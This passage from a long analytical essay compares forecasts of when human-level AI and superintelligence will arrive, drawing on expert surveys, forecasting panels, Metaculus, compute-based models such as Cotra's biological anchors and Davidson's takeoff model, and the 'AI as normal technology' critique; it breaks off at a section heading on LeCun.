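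The forecasts of respondents asked for years and those asked for probabilities are about twenty years apart, although the team assigns people to the two groups at random and their answers should agree. In 2023, the median respondent asked for years gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, by 2043. The median respondent asked for probabilities gave it a 30% chance of arriving in that time and a 50% chance within 40 years, by 2063.

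To combine the answers, the team fits a gamma distribution, a smooth curve commonly used for waiting times, to each person's three points. Each curve assigns a probability to every future year. The team then averages these probabilities for each year, and the headline date is the year in which the average crosses 50%.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data, varying these steps one at a time. The choice of curve made little difference to the combined forecast, but it badly distorted some individual respondents' forecasts. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, which the fitted curve turned into 99.98%.

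The method of averaging matters more. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2035 at 0%, 10% and 80%. The mean is 30% and the median is 10%. With the mean, a few people who expect HLMI soon can greatly raise the near-term probability, and a few who doubt it will ever come can lower the long-term probability. Adamczewski found this pattern in every case he showed. He used the median, but had very low confidence that it was an improvement.

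He was much surer that reports of the survey should show how far researchers disagree, which a single median date hides. On his analysis, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%. A quarter of respondents therefore thought it practically impossible by then, and another quarter thought it more likely than not.

### Every task and every occupation

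The largest effect of wording comes from asking about jobs instead of tasks. Grace's team asks some respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is defined by tasks, and others about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. In the 2016 survey, the forecast dates for occupations were 77 years later than those for tasks. In the latest round, they were 56 years later.

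This gap is very hard to justify, since an occupation is made up of tasks. 80,000 Hours wonders whether respondents imagined people still working as priests, for example, even though AI could do everything a priest does. But the question is about what machines could do, so a congregation's preference for a human should not affect the answer. According to Portfolio, the survey team does not know why the gap is so large, but thinks the different definitions and wordings may explain part of it.

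The writer Scott Alexander's simpler explanation, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, is that many respondents had no settled view. Someone who has spent a career on computer vision or robot arms may never have thought about when machines will be able to do everything. Small changes in the question can have large effects on an answer invented on the spot. The occupations question also follows questions about particular jobs, which may make respondents think of all the work that seems hard to automate.

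Adamczewski's solution is to combine the two sets of answers:

| Reading of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, averaged with the mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, averaged with the mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, averaged with the median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The same survey can therefore support 2047, 2073 or 2110. (Adamczewski's figure of 2110 for occupations differs slightly from the published 2116.) He found that the date for tasks had received far more publicity than the date for occupations, so people who follow the news are most likely to have seen 2047.

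It is debatable whether the two sets of answers should be combined. If the answers about occupations come from a misunderstanding, the combined date of 2073 is partly based on a mistake. But thinking about surgeons and lorry drivers one at a time may instead have reminded people of real obstacles that they overlooked when the question said "every task". Neither question's date should be treated as what researchers really believe, and most of them may not have a settled belief about the date.

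### What researchers expect after human-level AI

Grace's team has asked what would follow HLMI, but not when superintelligence would arrive. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reported that the median respondent to the 2016 survey gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty years. These numbers are close to those Müller and Bostrom got for superintelligence itself.

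The respondents also judged whether the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 29% thought this was likely or quite likely, 21% thought the chances were about even, and 50% thought it was unlikely or quite unlikely. According to 80,000 Hours, the researchers more recently put the chance of an intelligence explosion at about 50% once AI can do all tasks.

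Adding these gaps to the 2042 date does not produce a real forecast, because the answers came from different people eight years apart. Still, if the 2024 respondents thought as those of 2016 did, they would expect the dramatic speed-up sometime between the 2040s and the 2070s. Many of the later dates for superintelligence come from gaps like these, and depend on a slow takeoff as much as on a late AGI.

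Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reported on a more recent poll that asked about superintelligence by name. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, defining superintelligence as AI that considerably outperforms the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. About 21% of the researchers expected it in six to ten years, 13% expected it in more than 25 years, and 6% thought it already existed.

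Six per cent of this sample is about six people, and it is hard to see which system they could have meant. They may have read the definition loosely, as respondents probably also did with AGI, which 22% said already existed. The poll is too small to be strong evidence. If anything, it suggests that researchers' opinions had come to differ widely by the autumn of 2026.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

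The Forecasting Research Institute tries to get more considered answers by surveying the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at frontier AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. In the first three rounds, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explained their forecasts in writing.

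Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Institute asked the panel about AGI. To count as AGI in the survey, a system must be on sale and must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every occupation that is not mainly physical. It must do so at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

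People who quote the 2050 date tend to leave out the condition attached to it. Multiplying each conditional probability by 80% gives about a 20% chance of agreed AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional median would then fall in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median answers to separate questions may come from different people.

Unlike HLMI, this definition of AGI doesn't require robots, so plumbing and surgery can't explain the late date. Other parts of the definition could, because AI that fell short in a single profession or remained too expensive would not qualify. Nor would even a highly capable system that a company kept for its own use. The panel also has to agree that AGI exists, which could take a while after the fact. The bar is lower than TED-AI's in one way, since a 90th-percentile lawyer is not a top expert, but a company could still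 have an extremely powerful AI before the panel's question resolved as yes.

The panelists were not told to rule out government or company limits on AI, so some of the 20% chance of no AGI this century may reflect the possibility of treaties or bans.

The Institute did not ask when superintelligence would arrive, but it did ask how important AI would be by 2040, using a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Electricity is level 8 on this scale, agriculture level 9 and the rise of humans level 10. On average, experts gave level 10 a probability of 11%, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. A superintelligence that had existed for several years would surely belong at level 9 or 10, so most of the panel does not seem to expect one in the 2030s. But experts gave levels 9 and 10 a combined 35%, which is high for a group whose median date for AGI is 2050. Their average had risen a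 little since the summer of 2025, and the superforecasters' average had risen about twice as much.

The Institute asked panelists what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the "rapid" scenario best matched AI progress. This is the scenario closest to what the leaders of AI companies predict. The average expert answered 23%, which Murphy and colleagues reported as a 23% chance of the scenario by 2030. But someone who was certain of moderate progress and expected 23% of colleagues to disagree would have answered 23%, as would someone who saw a 23% chance that everybody would choose "rapid". The discussion under *Introducing LEAP* records that the Institute reworded the claim after a critic who writes as titotal objected. People still cite the original figure as a probability.

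The main result still holds after the correction. Murphy and colleagues found that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' claims that superintelligence was imminent. The experts also disagreed widely. On questions where forecasters could express uncertainty, about half of the total variation came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

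### Metaculus and the AI safety community

People who choose to forecast AI give earlier dates. In 2020, the median date for AGI on Metaculus was about fifty years away. By early 2025 it was 2031, and by February 2026 it was 2033.

Metaculus runs two popular questions on general AI. Alexander describes the easier one as requiring an AI that can pass the SAT (the American college entrance exam), interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The 2033 date is the forecast for the harder one, in which the AI must also put together a Lego set, do well in programming interviews and handle expert questions in every field. Each question includes a Turing test as well, in which judges try to tell the AI from a person.

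Another Metaculus question covers the time from "weak" AGI to superintelligence. It is one of the few standing forecasts of that gap, but it starts from the easier kind of general AI. An AI could pass a school exam and play video games long before it could do any AI research, so the gap may include years of ordinary progress as well as the takeoff. It is not comparable with Lifland's gap, which starts at the Automated Coder. Even a short forecast would depend heavily on how the question defines weak AGI and superintelligence.

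Superforecasters who do not specialise in AI have expected AGI to arrive much later. In 2022, 33 of them gave a 25% chance that AGI, as Metaculus defines it, would arrive by the late 2040s. A year later, the Samotsvety forecasters, who know more about AI, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, which must explain some of the difference. 80,000 Hours also notes that the 33 superforecasters had made predictions about the growth of computing power for training AI that soon proved wrong.

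In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed leading figures in AI safety, 59 of whom allowed their answers to be published. Half of these 59 gave median dates for AGI between roughly 2032 and 2037. Those dates are earlier than most researchers' forecasts, close to Metaculus's, and several years later than Kokotajlo's.

The 59 agree much more closely than the researchers surveyed in 2023, whose corresponding range ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. But individuals can still be very uncertain even when their medians are close together. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast for superintelligence had a 10th percentile of 2027 and a 90th percentile of 2195. People who attend the same meetings and read the same forecasts also tend to end up with similar dates, whether or not the dates are right.

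All these surveys came before METR's report of 5 November 2026. They cannot show whether the evidence that persuaded Lifland has persuaded anyone else.

### How earlier forecasts have turned out

Nobody can check forecasts of AGI's arrival yet, but Grace's team also asked about smaller milestones. Alexander checked which of the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey AI had reached by 2023. The experts' dates were too early for six and too late for six, so they showed no bias in either direction. They predicted that AI would be able to write a high-school history essay in 2023, which was exactly right. The outcome fell outside their 90% probability range only once, when AI had still not beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2023.

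The team asked the same questions again in the summer of 2022. This time nine milestones were reached earlier than expected, and none late or on time. Eight of the nine fell outside the experts' 90% range. Some had already been reached when the experts answered. For example, an AI had beaten professional poker players in 2019, but the respondents expected this in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and met five milestones that the respondents had placed between four and ten years away.

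Alexander suspects that the experts used much the same method both times and got lucky in 2016. People may say a task that sounds fairly hard is "five to ten years away" whatever the year is. He compares this with Platt's Law, the observation that forecasts of transformative AI always seem to be about thirty years off. If the experts had always given the same number of years, their dates would have slipped by six years between 2016 and 2022, whereas if they had been forecasting real dates and learned nothing new, the dates would not have changed. The median slip was three years, halfway between the two.

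The dates for mathematics have been especially unstable. In 2016 the experts expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals by 2066, and in 2022 they expected it by 2037. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported that the 2023 respondents thought it was 22 years away, in 2045. Some of this change is noise, since only a fraction of respondents see each question. But a date that moves 29 years earlier and then eight years later is very unlikely to rest on anyone's detailed model of what the task requires.

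The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has had a similar problem with METR's time horizons. When the spring survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The institute noted that this was already within the range of the experts' and superforecasters' predictions for the end of the year.

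Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 between April and December means doubling about every seven months, which was METR's original estimate. The experts may have extended a trend that had since sped up. Their longer-term forecasts were even more conservative. The median expert gave a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, which implies a doubling time of 18 months to two years. At the recent pace of one doubling every four months, models would reach that horizon less than six months after the Mythos result. Superforecasters did somewhat better, predicting 2028, and the public did worse, predicting 2037.

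So the median expert has been underestimating progress on benchmarks. This doesn't directly show that 2050 is too late for AGI, because an expert could accept that AI will soon do eight-hour software tasks and still doubt that it will outperform good professionals in every office job, for the reasons Naam gives about tidy tests and messy work. But an expert who was surprised by Mythos within three weeks should question what else they have got wrong by viewing AI the same way. Most of the errors since 2022 have also underestimated progress, which is a reason to move the surveys' dates somewhat earlier.

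Robotics is a partial exception. Several of the 2016 predictions whose dates proved too early involved physical skills or games. The experts had expected machines to fold laundry around 2021, for example. HLMI also requires machines to do physical work, so the surprises in language and coding are weaker evidence about HLMI than about an Automated Coder.

### Who answers

Critics of the AI Impacts surveys often point out that most invited researchers never reply. In the latest round, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* that such a response rate is normal for so large a mailing. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, but an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

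A low response rate matters only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. To reduce this risk, Grace's team pays respondents, sends reminders and describes the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting people with a particular worry. In 2023, about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. The peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also reports that most groups responded at similar rates.

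Differences in response rates probably made the survey's forecast dates later. People who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average, and those who did respond expected HLMI earlier than others. The survey probably also has too few people from the frontier AI companies, whose staff tend to give early dates, because these companies have been publishing less and less in the venues from which the team draws its names. It is unclear how much this matters. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of industry professionals and those of academics or people in policy, but "industry" covers far more than the frontier companies.

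The more serious weakness is that most respondents have not thought much about the question. In 2023, only about 10% said the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Grace lists inconsistent and unreliable predictions among the survey's main limitations, and says the numbers are rough estimates that need more dedicated analysis. She argues that they are still worth collecting because governments have to act on somebody's guess about the future, and the guesses of a few thousand informed people are often better than an official's unstated one.

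The surveys have the advantage of drawing on many more people than the forecasts in the previous section, several of which came from a small group who work together and relied on one company's data. A mistake in the AI Futures Model could not have affected the answers that 1,580 people gave in December 2024. But most of those people had no model, and averaging their answers does not produce one. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel makes a stronger case for later dates. Its members answered in 2026, left robots out of their forecasts and wrote down their reasons, and they still put AGI around the middle of the century.

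## The view that computing power sets the date

Forecasters who think computing power sets the date have an explicit model, unlike most of the researchers in those surveys. They assume that human-level AI mainly requires enough computing power and good enough algorithms, so its arrival date depends on when somebody can afford a large enough training run.

The main models of this kind forecast only when AI could do all cognitive work or would transform the economy, so predicting a date for superintelligence requires a separate argument.

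### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known model comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, developed the model after discussions with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, but stressed that the conclusions were her own.

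Cotra measured computing power in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations a chip performs. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP. Nobody knew how many it would take to train a transformative AI, so she chose six comparisons from biology, which she called anchors.

One anchor is the computation a human brain does in the first thirty years of life, which Cotra put at about 10^24 FLOP. The highest is the computation all animal brains have done over the whole of evolution. (She counted only nematode worms, because other animals added a negligible amount.) The more plausible anchors lie in between. They assume a neural network about as powerful as a brain, and they differ in the length of the tasks it has to learn. A network trained on tasks lasting weeks or years needs far more computation for each piece of feedback than one trained on one-second tasks,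 which gets feedback almost at once.

According to Epoch AI, Cotra spread 90% of her probability across the six anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low. The combined distribution spans more than 20 factors of ten. It is centred on about 10^36.5 FLOP, roughly thirty trillion times the amount used to train GPT-3.

She then projected three trends: how much a company or government would spend on one training run, how many FLOP a dollar would buy, and how far better algorithms would reduce the FLOP required. Together these give the largest training run that anyone could afford in each future year. If the model puts a 30% probability on transformative AI requiring less computation than that, it gives a 30% chance that transformative AI is affordable by that year. Her median estimate of 2050 was for when somebody could pay for the training, and building the AI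 could take longer.

When Cotra released her report, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she called the estimates "very much in flux" and asked people not to share the main graphs on social media.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her own median forecast for transformative AI from around 2050 to around 2040. She gave it a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what counted as transformative, had come to think that training on short tasks might be enough, and had seen AI improve faster than she expected.

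### The condition as a formula

Let C be the effective compute in today's largest training run and R the effective compute that the AI requires, both counted in terms of today's algorithms. If physical computing power grows by a factor p each year, and algorithms become a times as efficient each year, supply meets the requirement after t years, when

C × (p × a)^t = R

which gives

t = ln(R/C) / ln(p × a)

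Suppose some future AI requires 2,000 times the compute used in the largest known training run. If physical compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms do not improve, training runs reach that level in about 4.7 years. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and reaches that level in about 2.8 years. The table adds two slower cases and shows the effect of a requirement a thousand times larger.

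| Physical compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Years to close a 2,000-fold gap | Years to close a 2,000,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | No progress | 4.7 | 9.0 |
| 5x | 3x | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| 1.5x | 3x | 5.1 | 9.6 |
| 1.5x | 1.5x | 9.4 | 17.9 |

A thousandfold error in the computing requirement moves the date by only two and a half years in the fastest-growth case, but by eight and a half in the slowest. So when growth is fast, a forecaster can be badly wrong about the requirement and still get a reasonable date. Cotra's error was in the growth rate, which is more damaging.

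### Where the 2020 forecast went wrong

In 2025 John Crox compared the assumptions in Cotra's model, and in a later one by Tom Davidson, with what had actually happened, as Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts. Both models assumed that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown 10.7-fold. Cotra's model had to cross a gap of roughly twelve orders of magnitude, which would take about 21.5 years at the first rate and less than twelve at the second.

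Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about spending and the price of computing, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. Most of their error was in algorithmic progress, which they assumed to be about 30% a year, while the Epoch AI figure that Crox used was 200%.

Cotra had relied mainly on one paper about image recognition. It found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed even slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can optimise directly for a fixed test but not for transformative AI. But AlexNet's level of performance was an easy target by then, with few improvements left to find, and algorithms at the frontier of AI were improving much faster. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

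Crox put the corrected figures into Davidson's model and got AGI in 2030. Astral Codex Ten finds this encouraging for forecasting, since fixing a couple of inputs in 2020 would have produced a startlingly early date. The result is some evidence that the model's structure is sound. But the corrected date has only been shown to match what many people now believe, which is a weak test, and nobody will know until about 2030 whether it was right.

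### What Davidson's model and GATE add

Cotra's model gives a date but little information about how quickly AI would advance around it. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that this would take 10,000 times as much effective compute, though he thought anything from 10 to 100 million times as much was plausible.

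He first imagined that people built these systems but never used them. Effective compute would grow about fivefold a year at first, because a company could keep devoting a larger share of the world's AI chips to its biggest training run. Once that share couldn't rise much further, growth would fall to about 2.5-fold a year. Crossing the gap would take about eight years.

In practice, people would use the AI to improve algorithms, design chips and produce more of everything else, which would pay for bigger training runs. With this feedback included, Davidson's best-guess settings gave about five years. When he varied all the inputs together, the median was three years, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than twelve years. His median date for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than in Cotra's model. He kept her distribution for the requirement but allowed for higher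 spending, AI's help with research, and the possibility of automating more work by running huge numbers of copies.

Davidson's model also suggests that if AGI arrives early, takeoff will be fast. If the computing requirement is low, a company can meet it while its largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips, and then cross most of the gap by raising that share. With a high requirement, the company has to wait for factories to make more chips.

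Superintelligence was not Davidson's main subject, but he thought it would probably follow AGI in less than a year. Software efficiency was already doubling about once a year, and he expected AGI to multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold. Adding that to Crox's corrected date would put superintelligence in about 2031. The estimate assumes that a shortage of chips for experiments would not slow the research much, which other researchers dispute.

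In Epoch AI's model, *GATE* (2025), investment in AI depends on what AI can do. Spending on chips and research increases effective compute, which lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks. Output grows, and the economy invests part of it in more chips and research. In the model, better software improves every chip already in use, but benefiting from better hardware requires buying new chips.

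GATE also assumes that computing power costs much more per unit the faster the world adds to its stock. With the default settings, chips cost about a third more than their ordinary price if the stock grows by 10% in a year, and ten times the ordinary price if it doubles. The modellers chose these settings because the supply chain for AI chips is hard to expand, and did not estimate them from past chip sales, so the exact multiples mean little. The rise in cost still matters, because it would make it harder to bring the date forward by spending alone.

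The model assumes a single planner who invests for everyone's long-term benefit, whereas real AI companies race each other. It also leaves out any shortage of training data, an omission that Epoch AI warns could make the model's dates too early.

### Why growth might slow

People who hold this view expect the fivefold annual growth in computing power to slow eventually. A company spending $10 billion on a training run can probably find $50 billion, but four more fivefold increases would bring the cost to about $31 trillion, far more than any company or government could spend. Companies are also speeding up growth by shifting chips from other uses to their largest runs, which they can do only until they run out of chips to shift.

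Factories are also slow to build. *GATE* cites a study of 635 chip-factory projects between 1990 and 2020, in which the average time from the start of construction to production was 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region. A factory that can supply chips in late 2028 therefore has to be under construction by about the end of 2026. Even with enough chips, the time needed to move data between them could severely restrict any single training run larger than somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 FLOP, according to research that *GATE* also cites. Electricity and the heat it produces set a much higher limit.

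Several forecasters put the slowdown near the end of this decade. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) forecasts that it will begin around 2029. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that after 2027–2029, training compute will grow only a third or a quarter as fast as before. At that rate, it would take 20 to 25 years to match six years of scaling at the pace that followed ChatGPT. Companies would also be running out of natural text to train on at about the time the slowdown begins.

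On the compute view, if AI reaches the required level while computing power is still growing quickly, it will probably do so by the early 2030s. If it has not done so by then, the wait could be decades. A forecast with a median date of 2035 could therefore give a relatively low chance of arrival in 2035 itself, because the likely dates are either earlier or much later.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to measure the effect of a compute slowdown on METR's time horizons. They assumed that companies improve their algorithms by running experiments, so a shortage of computing power also slows algorithmic progress. Computing power and time horizons had both grown exponentially for years, and from this they derived that halving the growth rate of computing power would halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

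They applied the rule to OpenAI's own projections of its spending, in which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI would complete tasks that take people a month, at 50% reliability, in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. The delay is longer because AI reaches higher reliability later with or without the slowdown, so more of the progress toward it has to happen after growth slows.

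The evidence for their rule is modest. They tested one part of it, the link between training compute and time horizon, on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The fit was good but showed some signs of levelling off at the top. They also assume that AI researchers won't speed up progress without more chips. Finally, they used METR's original doubling time, which has since halved. Unless OpenAI's computing power also began to grow twice as fast, something other than the quantity of compute has been driving progress.

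### Ord's forecast, and faster progress since 2024

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks AI companies will soon reach a limit to scaling. Since 2024, they have put much more computing power into reinforcement learning. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) argued that this scales surprisingly poorly, and that most of the gain comes from letting a model think for longer, which makes every run more expensive. Meanwhile, companies had largely stopped scaling up pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

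The early increases in reinforcement learning were cheap because it took up little of the training budget. If it takes 1% of the budget, increasing it tenfold raises the total bill by 9%, but if it takes half, the same increase makes the bill five and a half times as large. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026), Ord estimated that companies could increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and could afford perhaps another tenfold after that. He therefore expected only a bit of slowing in 2026, and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He expected scaling to keep working, but thought it might matter about half as much as before, and he allowed that somebody might find a new way to scale.

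Epoch AI's reply the same day, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), questioned how long the problem will last, because the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly. Reasoning that is expensive this year may be cheap next year. The reply also found the data on how reinforcement learning scales too limited for a firm conclusion.

Epoch AI's April 2026 study of acceleration found that progress had sped up on three of its four measures. Reasoning models showed both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. Whether this is a stronger rebuttal depends on the cause, and Epoch AI could not say which of several simultaneous changes was responsible: more reinforcement learning, more computing power at the time of use, or writing out reasoning. If the cause was more reinforcement learning, the acceleration is what Ord would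 expect to see while such increases were still cheap.

The study also supports his claim that the gains are narrow. All three measures that accelerated focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily use reinforcement learning. The fourth, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions companies have not been training for. But the study had only about a year of earlier data for this measure, so it could have missed a change.

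The acceleration since 2024 does not refute Ord's forecast, which is about 2027 and later. METR's November report is a more serious problem for it. If AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, progress could stay fast after the cheap increases in reinforcement learning run out. Developments in 2027 should show fairly clearly which effect is stronger.

### How much would be enough?

The amount of computing power a human-level AI requires is the hardest input to defend, because forecasters can count chips and dollars but can't observe the requirement until somebody builds such an AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence, distrusted Cotra's anchors altogether. He expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant, much as no amount of money would have bought an aeroplane in 1900. No new approach has done that yet, although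 he was right that AI would probably arrive before the 2050s if either the current approach or a new one worked sooner than Cotra thought.

Another problem is that users can choose the inputs. One early reader adjusted the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet to match their own views and got a median of about 2030, about 20 years earlier than hers. The forecast also depends heavily on her estimate of the computing power required. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares two forecasts of transformative AI by 2070. Cotra's model gives about 35% when it uses superforecasters' estimates for some of the other inputs, but the median superforecaster's direct forecast was 3.75%. The superforecasters evidently did not accept her estimate of the requirement, or did not think that meeting it would be enough.

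The modellers reply that people can still learn something about the date from a very uncertain requirement. Holden Karnofsky, who explained the method in *Forecasting transformative AI* on Cold Takes, told sceptics that it was about "bounding, not pinpointing" the date. A commenter on Cotra's draft argued that someone who thinks data will be the main constraint can raise the requirement and replace algorithmic progress with the expected improvement in data collection. The model would still work, but its forecast would be later and vaguer.

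The formula partly supports this reply. *GATE* allows the requirement to be from 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP, a hundred-million-fold range. At the recent growth rate of 10.7-fold a year, effective compute would cross that range in less than eight years. At Davidson's slower rate of 2.5-fold, it would take about twenty years. Cotra's most extreme anchors mattered little for a similar reason. Astral Codex Ten notes that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the anchor based on a human brain learning tasks that last hours to days would barely change her result.

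But giving one input a wide distribution protects a forecast only against errors in that input. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out in 2022 that Cotra had used single values for algorithmic progress and for the fall in computing prices. One of these was the input she got most wrong. As a result, her model gave less than a 10% chance of AI arriving as early as the typical forecaster now expects.

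Later modellers have tried to replace the biology with something they can measure, as the AI Futures Project did when it based its requirement on time horizons. The change makes a large difference. *GATE* starts from a largest training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP at the beginning of 2025. At 10.7-fold growth a year, the largest run would reach about 6 × 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2027. Cotra counted in terms of 2020 algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year from 2020 to 2025, the 2027 figure would be about 1.5 × 10^31 FLOP on her scale.

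The bottom of *GATE*'s range is nearly seventy times that. Anyone who expects AI to take over AI research in 2027 must therefore believe that this research needs far less computing power than all the tasks in the economy, that Cotra's central anchors are much too high, or that AI will make effective compute grow even faster than it has so far.

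## The view that superintelligence is distant or cannot be dated

Most compute-based forecasts assume that today's approach to AI will eventually reach human level. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks it never will. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, thinks forecasters read far too much into benchmark scores. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to become much more capable, but they think it will take decades to transform the economy, and they doubt that "superintelligence" is a coherent idea. These critics give few dates, so the best way to test their arguments is to ask what evidence would disprove each one.

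### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will remain a tool under human control and will spread at the pace of earlier technologies. They don't use "normal" to mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

*AI as Normal Technology* separates invention, innovation and adoption. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into products, and people and organisations decide whether to use them. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so faster invention may do little to speed up the other two. In slides with the same title, Narayanan uses programming as an example. The language model is the invention and the AI code editor is the product. Early adopters make simple apps with it, and people adapt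 only later to software that can be tailored to each of them. He adds that testing a model does not show whether the products built on it are useful.

In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that transformative effects will take decades. They call this their median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They say they do not know what will come afterwards. They argue that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have planned for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. They also reject a fast takeoff, so they see no need to look further ahead.

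In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 had won them new readers, because their thesis had never depended on one release. For the same reason, a single impressive model would not refute it. It would be better evidence against the thesis if hospitals, courts and banks handed over important work to AI within a few years.

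Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker when applied to AI research. An AI company can use a new model to build the next one without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it, and METR's November report on Anthropic was about this kind of internal use. AI could therefore overtake human experts inside a company while the rest of the economy was still adopting older products. To rule that out, Narayanan and Kapoor would need to show that there is a limit on how fast invention itself can proceed, and evidence about adoption can't show that.

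Other critics challenge the comparison with earlier technologies. *ai is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with the past. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI can keep acquiring abilities until it has every human ability. He thinks it can, because companies can pay people to record themselves doing almost any task and then train AI on the recordings.

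### What businesses have gained so far

The economic evidence mostly fits the normal-technology view. Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world* cites a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which only 37% of 1,719 respondents across 97 countries said AI had contributed to their operating profits. McKinsey's own report, *The state of AI in 2026*, shows no change in that share from a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of companies with revenue above $1 billion that were scaling up AI agents rose from 27% to 40%. AI use among American firms generally rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

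A study of programmers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found a similar gap between activity and results. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. With the 180% increase, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before.

The historian of technology Vinsel (2026) says in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* that people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

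The profit figures are weak evidence about when superintelligence will arrive. Competition may force firms to pass the savings on to customers, and even Kokotajlo's forecast does not require most firms to be profiting from AI in 2026. The coding study is more relevant, because several early forecasts rely on estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. If writing code stops being the slow part of the work, a large increase in code could produce a much smaller increase in progress at AI companies too.

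### LeCun's case against language models

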